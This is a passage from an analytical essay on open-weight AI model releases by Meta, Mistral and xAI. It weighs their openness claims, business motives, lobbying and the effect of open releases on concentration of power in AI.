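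By this standard all three companies fall short. Mensch told Goldman that Mistral was "as open as you can be", but she noted that it did not publish its training data. Some non-profit laboratories do, including the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models. Mistral's pitch to investors had faulted its rivals for not disclosing their data, but customers who download a Mistral model are not told what it was trained on either.

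Releasing a model without its training data weakens the claim that scrutiny makes open models safer. It matters less to Zuckerberg's argument about the balance of power, because someone can use a model for self-defence without knowing what it was trained on. That argument depends on who can run the model and on what terms.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West examined power more directly in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature*. They accepted that open models can offer some transparency and let people reuse and extend them, but found that openness alone does not break up the concentration of power in AI, because developers still need computing power, data and labour on a scale that few can afford. Open releases can even strengthen a large company. Meta created PyTorch and later passed it to an independent foundation.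 When outsiders build with the same tools as Meta, the company can more easily adopt their work and hire people who already know its methods.

The 2026 releases partly support this, since they have spread the ability to use strong models more than the ability to make them. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, far more than most people allowed to download it could afford. But Meta says that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 816 of those 1,024 gigabytes. The two computers are expensive for a household, but a small law firm or a university department could afford them.

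### Who gains from each argument

Being behind competitors doesn't explain the companies' release record very well by itself. Critics of Meta say that openness suits a company that is behind. Nolan thought Meta's renewed emphasis on openness might be an attempt to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But Meta was also behind when it turned to closed models, and xAI was not publishing its recent models when Musk reportedly told staff in August 2026 that the company had "fallen behind" (Pearl, 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*).

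Each company's business explains more about its releases. Meta gave away its best models while it made its money from advertising, and stopped when it began to charge for access. Mistral can afford to publish its flagship because many of its customers pay for help in adapting and running models. Each company has also been most open towards people who were unlikely to compete with it. Llama 2's licence kept the model from the biggest rival platforms, Grok 2.5's from other AI developers, and Large 4's from competing hosts.

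Platformer made a similar complaint about the policies in Zuckerberg's August essay. Faster approval for data centres would help Meta rent out computing power, and export controls on chips would hold back its Chinese rivals in open models. Looser rules on training data would help it defend against lawsuits from writers and artists, and legal protection for distillation would let it learn from stronger laboratories' models. The policies closely match Meta's interests, but some would also help its competitors, who need data centres too, and policies that benefit Meta can also benefit the public.

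Zuckerberg's 2024 essay openly set out Meta's commercial reasons for publishing its models alongside the safety argument. Meta's commercial interest is a reason to check that argument but does not refute it, because whether published models help defenders more than attackers does not depend on whether Meta profits.

The closed laboratories also have interests. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation or open-weight models from China. Oman Observer reports that American companies increasingly use these cheap models to cut their AI bills, so a warning that led to restrictions would bring customers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic says that it does not want a ban and that more capable releases should face stronger safety testing. Open models would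 have more difficulty passing a strict test, because their makers cannot rely on monitoring or recall. Such testing would help Anthropic's sales, but someone who sincerely feared misuse would also propose it.

On both sides of the debate, a company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its lobbying. OpenAI lost potential sales when it delayed Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Mistral took a commercial risk with Large 4, although its licence reduced that risk. Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark is harder to interpret, because both caution and profit were reasons to keep the weights private. Zuckerberg may have become more worried about safety as his models improved, as he told senators in 2023 he might. He may also have found a respectable reason to protect a new source of income.

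Meta's openness would not be dependable even if the company were completely sincere. Between April 2025 and October 2026, it published its leading models, stopped, and then resumed with weaker ones. Meta is not obliged to publish its next model, and neither are Mistral and xAI. Bostrom's objection to OpenAI's early openness applies to all three, since a policy that a company can reverse at will is a poor guarantee against a future monopoly.
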